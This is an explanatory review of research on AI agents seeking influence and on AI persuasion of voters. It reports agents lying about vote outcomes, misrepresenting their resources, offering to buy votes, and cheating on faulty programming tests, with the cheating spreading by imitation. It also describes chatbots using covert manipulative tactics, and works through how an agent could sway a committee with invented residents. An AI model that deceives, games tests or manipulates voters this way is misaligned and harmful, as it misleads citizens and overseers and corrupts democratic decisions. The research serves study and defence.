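Records of what agents did can distinguish offers from purchases. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) checked such records in five simulated towns built by their company, Emergence AI. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools, and ran for 15 days. Agents could put proposals to a vote at the town hall, and a proposal passed with 70% approval. Votes could redistribute resources or delete an agent, and agents that ran out of energy died.

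The four towns that were each populated by a single model had very different outcomes. Ten copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, committed no violence, theft or arson, and all survived. The ten copies of Grok 4.1 Fast died within four days, and those of GPT-5-mini never voted and also died out. All the Gemini 3 Flash agents survived, but the number of crimes in their town rose steadily. In a fifth town with all four models, agents voted more than anywhere else and agreed less, and three of the ten survived.

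Agents in the short-lived Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but the researchers could verify only two purchases across all five towns. In one, an agent traded a vote for another vote. In the other, an agent paid credits for a vote, but the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the payment. No agent completed a bribe to harm or pressure a third agent. An agent in the mixed town did lie about the voting procedure, claiming that a proposal had passed when voters had rejected it 37 hours earlier.

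These agents had a motive resembling the bottling agent's, since a vote could help them stay alive. Akkil and colleagues list prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but not on buying votes. So the models readily thought of buying votes when it might have helped them, but they were bad at it. The figures come from one representative run per town, although the researchers say other runs had broadly similar outcomes. The researchers also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

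The audit suggests caution about any count of manipulation that relies on a language model's labels. The classifier flagged 28 acts of deception in the mixed town, and the records confirmed 12. Some of the rejected flags were for agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. Claude, whose town had no crimes, had the most confirmed deceptions. In 18 cases, its agents claimed to have no credits left and asked for help while they still held some.

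### Voting as a means to finish other work

The experiment closest to the bottling agent's position is *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents the task of rebuilding programs, each with its own deadline and budget of credits. All of them needed time on a single shared machine. In each round, the agents made bids, gave their reasons and could bargain in private. Each then cast a ballot that ranked the agents and proposed how much time each should get, and a scheduler allocated machine time based on the ballots. The agents' task was to write working code, so the ballot mattered only as a way to get machine time.

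Kumar and colleagues examined more than 1,500 records from eight models. Agents developed standing agreements without being asked, such as taking turns at the front of the queue, and sometimes kept them to their own disadvantage. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." But some agents formed coalitions that favoured a partner over others with similar claims, and a few tried to divide their rivals.

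The lasting agreements appeared mainly in recent models and required memory of earlier tasks. The broken promises in the Hierarchical Game may therefore reflect older models and short games more than a general limit of language models. The reliability that makes an agent a better colleague would also make it more effective at buying votes.

These agents formed coalitions without being told to, which is some evidence that agents can discover such tactics themselves. However, the researchers had given them a vote and told them to negotiate, and every voter was a rival that was also bargaining. An agent would have to go further to work out for itself that somebody else's election affects its task. It would also have to hide its reason for taking part, whereas the agents in this queue all knew what the others wanted.

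### Copying a trick that worked

An agent that wouldn't think of cheating on its own may still copy it from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that tricked the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Code that passed the faulty test counted as cheating.

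When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals permission, and that any visible cheat, even a rejected one, shows the method.

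The behaviour also spread without marks of approval. Vaid placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted. In teams, 82% of agents then still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

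Vaid uses this to explain a failure in a swarm of AI research agents, which Paglieri and colleagues described in a 2026 case study. Some agents cheated, and some reported the cheating to the others but had no way to stop it. Kumar and colleagues cite the same study as an example of agents auditing one another and exposing cheats without being told to. A group of agents can therefore produce critics as well as imitators, but the critics need some power to undo what the system has already accepted.

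Peers can also restrain an agent. In Emergence World, crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived among copies of themselves, but 0.4% when they lived in the mixed town. That comparison involves three Grok agents in a single run, so it is much weaker evidence than Vaid's.

If imitation works the same way in politics, agents that see a town's online consultation count comments from invented residents would learn that the trick works and how to do it. But Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, and an agent that copies a forbidden line of code might still refuse to deceive a town. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so seeing a cheat didn't always create a general habit.

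### One malicious account among 20, and among 100

Most of these experiments concern what agents do to win influence, but *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) looked at the effect on simulated voters. The researchers gave residents of the fictional town of Storhampton accounts on a working server of Mastodon, a social network. Bill Fredrickson ran for mayor on jobs and tax breaks for local industry, and his opponent Bradley ran on environmental rules and social programmes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played everyone, and the researchers polled the agents every half hour for one simulated day.

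In the control run, the voters' goal was to have a good day and vote. Bradley started ahead, but his lead disappeared during the day. In another run, the researchers told one resident, Glenn, to win support for Bill through disinformation and other manipulation, and had him use the network more often than the others. Among 20 agents, Bradley's lead was almost gone after five half-hour steps. Among 100 agents, Glenn made little difference compared with the control.

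Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that a larger electorate dilutes a single manipulator's influence, so the number of manipulators would have to grow with it. By that reasoning, five manipulators among 100 residents would have as much influence as one among 20, though the researchers didn't test five. An AI swarm could supply the extra accounts cheaply.

Even the result among 20 agents is weak. Glenn at most sped up a change that also happened without him. Each agent accounts for about five percentage points, so a few agents changing their minds can erase a lead. The researchers also describe only one run of each kind at each population size. Glenn was following orders, so the simulation tests what a manipulator can do to simulated voters but gives no evidence that an agent would choose to manipulate them.

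### What can carry over to human societies

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study groups of interacting agents for their own sake and not as imitations of human society. They think that a true society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large population with lasting interactions, and that nobody has yet built one with all four. A group of five agents electing a manager, for example, is far too small.

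Of the behaviour seen in these simulations, that of the agent seeking influence is the most likely to carry over to human votes, because the same model could also be running a real bottling plant. If it offers favours for votes when winning office brings rewards, a company has reason to check whether it does the same when a town's vote affects a target it has been given. The inference is limited because the model in the simulation is responding to particular prompts and dealing with other agents rather than people.

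The arithmetic of voting is also the same for people, so a split opposition protects an incumbent among five councillors just as it does among five language models.

The reactions of simulated voters are a much poorer guide to how real voters would react. When copies of one model play all the voters, a message that sways one is likely to sway many. Residents of a real town differ more, know one another outside the platform and have more than a day to change their minds. Storhampton's initial preference for Bradley may have come from the left-leaning tendency that other researchers have found in language models. These differences could make real people harder or easier to influence, so only experiments on people can measure the effect.

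The size of the electorate also matters, particularly for buying votes. One vote in the Hierarchical Game is a fifth of the total. In a town of 5,000 voters, an agent could easily write to everyone, but it would need something to offer each of them, and any recipient could show the message to a journalist or the police. Private deals are therefore more plausible in a council or committee than in a public referendum.

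The simulations would apply more directly if people let agents such as Grandi's voting avatars decide for them, because then the voters would be language models too. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that consults five others before answering a question on somebody's behalf. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models still did well with one or two such advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

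Trusting a majority is often sensible, because several independent advisers are less likely to be wrong together. But an avatar can be misled if it treats five voices as independent when one party controls three of them. An agent could therefore sway a town's avatars with voices it controls, as the bottling agent tries to sway residents with invented neighbours. Ko and colleagues used questions with a correct answer, so an avatar's owner could at least run a similar test before trusting it. Whether the town should have a second bottling line has no correct answer, so on a question like that the owner would have to rely on the record of their own wishes.

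## Experiments on people: how far AI can move opinions and votes

Several research teams have measured how far AI systems can sway real people rather than simulated voters, in some cases shortly before a real election. In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI system which side to argue for. The results are therefore evidence about whether AI can sway people, but they provide little evidence about whether it would choose to campaign.

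### Conversations before real elections

Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation. They knew they were talking to an AI and, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), that it would try to persuade them.

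The conversations moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points towards the candidate the chatbot argued for, and about a third of that shift remained after 41 days. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of Nature.

Someone can move on this scale without changing their vote. A person who goes from 20 to 23, for example, still prefers Harris. Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, and they repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table compares people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

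| Election | Chatbot's candidate | Difference in stated votes for that candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures overstate what a single campaign's chatbot could achieve, because the comparison group had just heard the case for the other side. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot became 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote for her, compared with their earlier answers. The equivalent gain for Trump was 1.4 points. The Canadian and Polish estimates are also imprecise. The estimate for Nawrocki, for example, is compatible with an effect anywhere from 2.2 to 10.3 points.

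The researchers told the US chatbots to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents from voting. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters, while opponents' didn't change significantly.

The effect was much larger in the vote most like the town's. In the week before the US election, 501 people in Massachusetts talked to a chatbot that argued for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support moved by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup, according to a referee's report in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the peer review file Nature published with the article. This may be because most Americans already had firm views about Trump but few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, people would also be easier to persuade in a local vote on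 a bottling line. But the sample was small, and the town's residents can look at the field and ask their neighbours.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The models raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then estimated how much various changes to the chatbot added to this effect.

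| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

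Tailoring adds little, which is surprising because much of the worry about AI campaigns is about tailoring. Clogger writes a separate message for each voter, and the bottling agent tells young parents about a playground and pensioners about their taxes. On these figures, both would gain more by making a longer, more factual case to everyone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages in experiments on controversial issues in the US.

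Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, contrary to Hackenburg and colleagues. The two groups may have tested different things. Argyle's interactions were meant to make people think an issue through, whereas Hackenburg's most persuasive chatbots used the conversation to deliver more claims. Lin's Canadian experiment also suggests that facts account for much of the persuasive effect. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its before-and-after gain in stated votes fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

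The second model in the table is a reward model, which Hackenburg and colleagues trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9. That roughly matches an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so persuasion at that level doesn't require a leading company's cooperation.

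The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Across all the experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

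The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't detectably more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of both this study and Lin's, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce more claims probably runs short of true ones. Models won more votes from El and Zou's second set of simulated voters without inventing more numbers on average, which would fit this explanation.

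### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot that moves people by 9 points matters less if any competent campaigner can do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies, while the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

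| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and the best could win £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After two sessions with it, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

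The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits reduced the AI's claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

This matters for an agent trying to pass as a resident, because an instant 300-word answer to a question about lorries doesn't look like a neighbour's. Participants rated the slower AI as more human. In a one-to-one conversation, the bottling agent would lose about 4 of its 14 points by disguising itself convincingly. It would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and it could hold hundreds of these conversations at once.

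The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

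The canvassers had to work by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may be more persuasive in speech or face to face. They also note that all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. The AI may not be more persuasive than a friend, or a councillor whom residents have known for years.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A town therefore can't count on residents to notice when an agent makes inaccurate claims.

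### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

The persuasion studies didn't separate honest argument from manipulation. A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tried to do so with the company's Gemini 3 Pro. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

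A third of the participants, the control group, read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them in a set direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

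In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one such tactic when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% when they hadn't, but the two versions were about equally effective. People who talked to either version were more likely than those who read cards to change sides, become surer of their existing view and agree to sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to donate to a campaign group. Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the other studies. The control group also read one-sided material, which makes this a stricter test than a comparison with a neutral chat.

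Some tactics may have backfired. Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned an out-group. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. Gemini had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on supplements. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on almost every measure.

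On policy questions, Gemini with a hidden aim persuaded people about as well whether or not it was instructed to use manipulative tactics. This may be because both versions hid what they were trying to achieve. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason. If manipulation is defined as covert influence instead, both versions manipulated people.

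The 8.8% figure is the closest these studies come to measuring propensity, because nobody had asked for those tactics. If a company told its agent to win the town vote honestly, the agent might still use some scaremongering. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the secrecy, and a language model decided what counted as a tactic. Many human politicians also appeal to fear, so they too would score above zero.

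The same caution applies to the more favorable finding in Lin's article that chatbots persuaded people politely and with facts. Vargiu and Nai, who were among the article's referees, point out in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that the prompts had asked for polite, factual persuasion. They suggest the chatbots had simply been "effective in following precise prompts". The politeness of Lin's chatbots and the covert goal of DeepMind's don't show how an agent would campaign if it had only a production target.

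### How far the results carry over to real voters

Almost everyone in these studies was paid to take part through an online panel. Another of Lin's referees objected that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, whereas real campaigns face distracted and cynical voters. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, which partly answers the objection.

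That shows people will tolerate a political chatbot once they have started a survey, but not that they would start the conversation at home. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions under which AI persuades best may be the hardest to reproduce in ordinary life. This is the most serious of the objections for the bottling agent, which can write to every resident but can't make them reply. If one resident in twenty held a full conversation and moved by 10 points, the average opinion in the town would move by half a point.

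None of the studies recorded how people actually voted. The donations and petitions partly address this gap, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice and a different kind of act from voting for a candidate. Some evidence also suggests that changing opinions and changing behaviour are separate skills. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which a system's effects on attitudes didn't predict its effects on actions. For this reason, they gave the fundraising AI a different strategy that used concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

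Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness or inattention would be unlikely to produce an effect that lasts for months, and they still found some effect when they contacted participants again in September 2026.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, US election | 2 to 3 points | 41 days | about a third |
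| Hackenburg 2025, GPT-4o | not comparable with the average above | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg 2026, AI | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points |
| Hackenburg 2026, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 points, not detectable |
| Hackenburg 2026, donations to charity | 21.3 pence | about 4.5 months | not detectable |

The reply suggests that the 1.9 points that lasted were a real change of mind, but it can't establish that the other 11 were. Those 11 may include both real opinions that faded and answers that never reflected an opinion.

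The decay of persuasive effects matters less for votes than for opinions in general, because a vote takes place on a known date and an agent can hold its conversations in the final week. By the time residents drift back to their old views, the company has its permission and may have started building. Keeping a town persuaded for two years would be much harder for an agent, although none of these studies tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

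The statistical objections have mostly been answered. One referee complained that Lin and colleagues had tested dozens of outcomes without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce. The published supplement includes that correction, and all six differences in stated votes remain significant.

### Changing what voters see of one another

All the studies so far pair one person with one persuader. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this setup only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. In a group, people also respond to how they expect others to vote, and an agent can influence that expectation without arguing about the issue.

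*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a voter game. Players belong to one of two parties. Each player has a reason to vote for their own party, but also to avoid deadlock, which happens if neither party reaches a supermajority. Before voting, players see how some of the others intend to vote, and an "influence network" determines whose intentions each player sees.

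Verdict reported that people in the experiments responded to these polls fairly consistently. They nearly always voted for their own party if the poll suggested that it could reach a supermajority or that deadlock was likely. If the other party seemed about to reach a supermajority, about half of them switched.

Stewart and colleagues found that the network connecting players can favour one party even when both parties are the same size and every player has the same influence. They call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. According to SciTechDaily, it let one of two equally popular parties win up to 60% of simulated elections. They also found networks with a similar structure in the US federal government and eight European legislatures.

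In an invented example, the twelve members of a town committee are split evenly over a second bottling line, and either side needs eight votes to win. Each member knows their own voting intention and sees those of two others. Each member's intention is also visible to exactly two others, so nobody has more influence than anyone else.

| Members | Whom each one sees | Apparent support for the line | Vote |
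|---|---|---|---|
| Six supporters | one supporter, one opponent | 2 of 3 | yes |
| Three opponents | two supporters | 2 of 3 | half switch to yes |
| Three opponents | two opponents | 0 of 3 | no |

The supporters never see a majority against them, so none of them switches, and the opponents can never get the votes they need. Three of the opponents see only people who agree with them, so they reassure one another but not the other three, who think the line is about to win. If each of those other three has a one-half chance of switching, at least two will switch half the time, which gives the line the eight votes it needs.

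Bots can produce the same effect in a fair network. Stewart and colleagues found that a few strategically placed bots or zealots, who never change their declared vote, can bias the result further. Suppose every committee member sees one supporter and one opponent. Counting themselves, everyone sees a majority for their own side, and the vote ends in deadlock. An agent now adds three invented residents who say they back the line, and shows them to all six opponents. Each opponent then counts four of six people in favour. If each again switches with a probability of one half, the line wins 89% of the time, even though the invented residents have no vote.

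These false neighbours only need to post something short, like "I'm voting yes", without persuading anyone, so the agent loses nothing by writing as briefly and slowly as a person. If people care how others will vote, running these accounts is a better use of the agent's effort than holding long conversations.

In the game they do care, because deadlock leaves them worse off. So do members of a committee that has to reach a decision, or of a party group that wants to vote together. A resident alone in a polling booth has much less reason to care, because they can vote no without being worse off if everybody else votes yes. The result therefore applies best to small bodies that need a broad majority, and may not apply to an ordinary referendum.

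The pattern also doesn't require a manipulator, since a social network that shows people whatever holds their attention could accidentally hide one side's strength from the other. The bots in the game and the chatbots in the persuasion studies did what the researchers had set them up to do.

A simple defence is for the clerk to poll all twelve members by name and announce the total before the vote. Everyone then learns that the committee is split six to six, and the three invented residents no longer have any influence.

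## From changed minds to changed election results

To overturn a majority, an agent that can change minds in conversation also has to get enough people to talk to it, and their new opinions have to last until polling day. The number of votes it switches is the product of three factors:

votes switched = people reached × share who engage × share of those who change their vote and stick to it

Suppose a million people vote and one candidate leads by 10,000 votes, 505,000 to 495,000. Each voter who switches from the leader to the rival cuts that lead by two, so 5,000 switches would produce a tie and 5,001 would reverse the result. Getting a non-voter to vote for the rival, or a supporter of the leader to stay at home, cuts the lead by only one.

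If the agent reaches all million voters, 5% of them engage, and 1 in 100 of those 50,000 people switch candidates and don't switch back, 500 votes change. The margin falls from 10,000 to 9,000, and the same candidate wins.

### The same sum with measured figures

The 5% was a guess, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured a much lower figure, about 0.9%, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran an advertisement on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

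In a separate survey experiment, they found that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. The table combines these figures with the 2.1-point gain in stated votes for Harris that Lin and colleagues measured, on the assumption that everyone in the electorate of a million sees the advertisement.

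| Inputs | People who engage | Share who switch | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Policy question, straight after the chat | 8,845 | 13% | 1,150 | 2,300 |
| Policy question, a month later | 8,845 | 5% | 442 | 884 |
| Presidential vote, straight after the chat | 8,845 | 2.1% | 186 | 372 |
| Presidential vote, 41 days later | 8,845 | 0.7% | 62 | 124 |

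The last row assumes that shifts in stated votes fade as fast as the shifts in preference in Lin's study, where about a third of the shift remained. Even if every conversation took place just before the vote, as in the most favourable row, the effect would cover less than a quarter of the margin. At this rate of engagement, 57% of the people who talked to the chatbot would have to switch sides to reverse the result.

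The rows also tend to overstate the chatbot's effect, because they count everyone it moved as a switch from the other side. Some participants in the policy experiment had been indifferent, and an indifferent person who would otherwise have stayed at home adds one vote to the margin instead of the two that a switch adds.

A campaign this weak could still decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, so 269 people switching from Bush to Gore would have reversed the result. But few elections are that close, and an agent that needs to change the result of a particular election can't choose how close it will be.

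### What it costs to get a conversation

Chen and colleagues recruited people in several ways and estimated what each would cost per vote, assuming the 5-point effect that lasted a month.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube campaign advertisement, no chatbot | none | $100 |

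The chatbot looks cheaper than the YouTube advertisement, but this depends on how Chen and colleagues adjusted for real-life conditions. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where viewers needn't pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and made no such reduction for the chatbot. They acknowledge both choices.

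With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost per vote would rise to between $340 and $530. That reduction is probably too large, because someone who chooses to answer a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But some reduction is reasonable, because Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less than the paid panel did.

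Even on the published figures, the main obstacle is holding enough conversations with voters, not money. The 5,001 votes in the example would cost between $240,000 and $370,000, which many campaigns could afford. But the agent would need about 100,000 conversations, and showing the advertisement to every voter would produce fewer than 9,000. The survey panel has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so using all of them would yield about 5,500 votes scattered across the country.

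In a town of 5,000 voters, the bottling agent's advertisement would start about 44 conversations and change two votes. The real number could be higher, because residents may be keener to discuss a plant next door than Facebook users are to chat with a university's bot. Posing as neighbours might also get more residents to reply, but it probably wouldn't make the conversations more persuasive. Chen and colleagues told some of their chatbots to claim to be human and found no difference in effect.

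An agent would therefore gain more from a larger audience than from better arguments. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. One post that the local newspaper repeats could help the bottling agent more than weeks of tailored messages.

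### People who already consult a chatbot

Advertising is unnecessary if voters start the conversation themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In an electorate of a million, that would be 80,000 people, about nine times as many as the advertisement brings in. If their chatbots persuaded 1 in 16 of them to switch to the same side, the example election would be roughly tied.

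This is the largest audience in any of these calculations, but it is hard to exploit. The 80,000 people use chatbots from several companies, and an agent that plans production at a bottling plant controls none of those chatbots. Most of these people ask for facts, such as the date of the election, and seldom ask whom to vote for. A company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone who gains control of one, is therefore best placed to influence them.

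A chatbot could also affect the result by accident. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which chatbots' accuracy was mostly between 92% and 95% on questions about when, where and how to vote, and who may do so. If each of the 80,000 people asked one such question, between 4,000 and 6,400 would get a wrong answer. Many would find the right answer elsewhere, and the errors would largely cancel out if they affected both sides equally. But the chatbots were less accurate in Spanish than in English, so one side could lose more votes if Spanish speakers favour it.

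### What campaigns have achieved in the field

In survey experiments, researchers make sure participants see a message and then ask their opinions. In field experiments, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters as it normally would, and researchers compare them with voters it didn't contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. The average effect in the paper's nine new experiments was also zero.

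They found persuasive effects in two rare circumstances. In one, a candidate had taken unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, the campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers immediately measured the effect, which later faded. Many chatbot experiments resemble the second case because they also measure opinions right after the conversation.

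Some voters may be persuadable even when the average effect is zero. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman describe how the canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to find which voters its message moved. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. An agent could run such tests continuously and cheaply, which seems a more realistic advantage than an irresistible argument. At that rate, it would still need about 89,000 conversations, all with persuadable voters, to switch 5,001 votes.

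Newer models are more persuasive. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported that later models raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. If the larger immigration effect faded at the same rate as the earlier one, the campaign in the table would switch about 690 votes instead of 442. The researchers again paid people to take part, so the new result doesn't show that finding an audience has become any easier.

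The 5,001 switches in the example amount to half a percentage point of the electorate. A simple experiment would need almost 160,000 people in each group to detect a change that small reliably. Kalla and Broockman's field results are therefore strong evidence against large effects, but a campaign could still reverse a one-point lead with an effect too small for most experiments to detect.

### Two readings of the 2024 and 2026 elections

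Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, many observers expected AI to cause more trouble than it had in 2024. The *Science* article on AI swarms had warned of fake accounts that imitate whole communities. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that AI was making it cheaper for foreign operatives to spread deceptive messages while the federal government cooperated less with states and companies. *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses* (O'Neill, 2026) questioned whether US election security could adapt as fast as those threats were growing.

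The results gave the sceptics more support. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, as KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports. James Talarico, a Democrat, won his Senate race in Texas after an AI-generated advertisement showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

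Foreign campaigns also had trouble finding an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes three groups of China-linked accounts on X that drew most of their attention from one another. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger produced more than 150,000 posts and used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. In terms of the equation, these operations sent many messages but reached few people. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites anonymous sources on a classified assessment by US intelligence agencies. According to these sources, the agencies concluded that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, but found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered.

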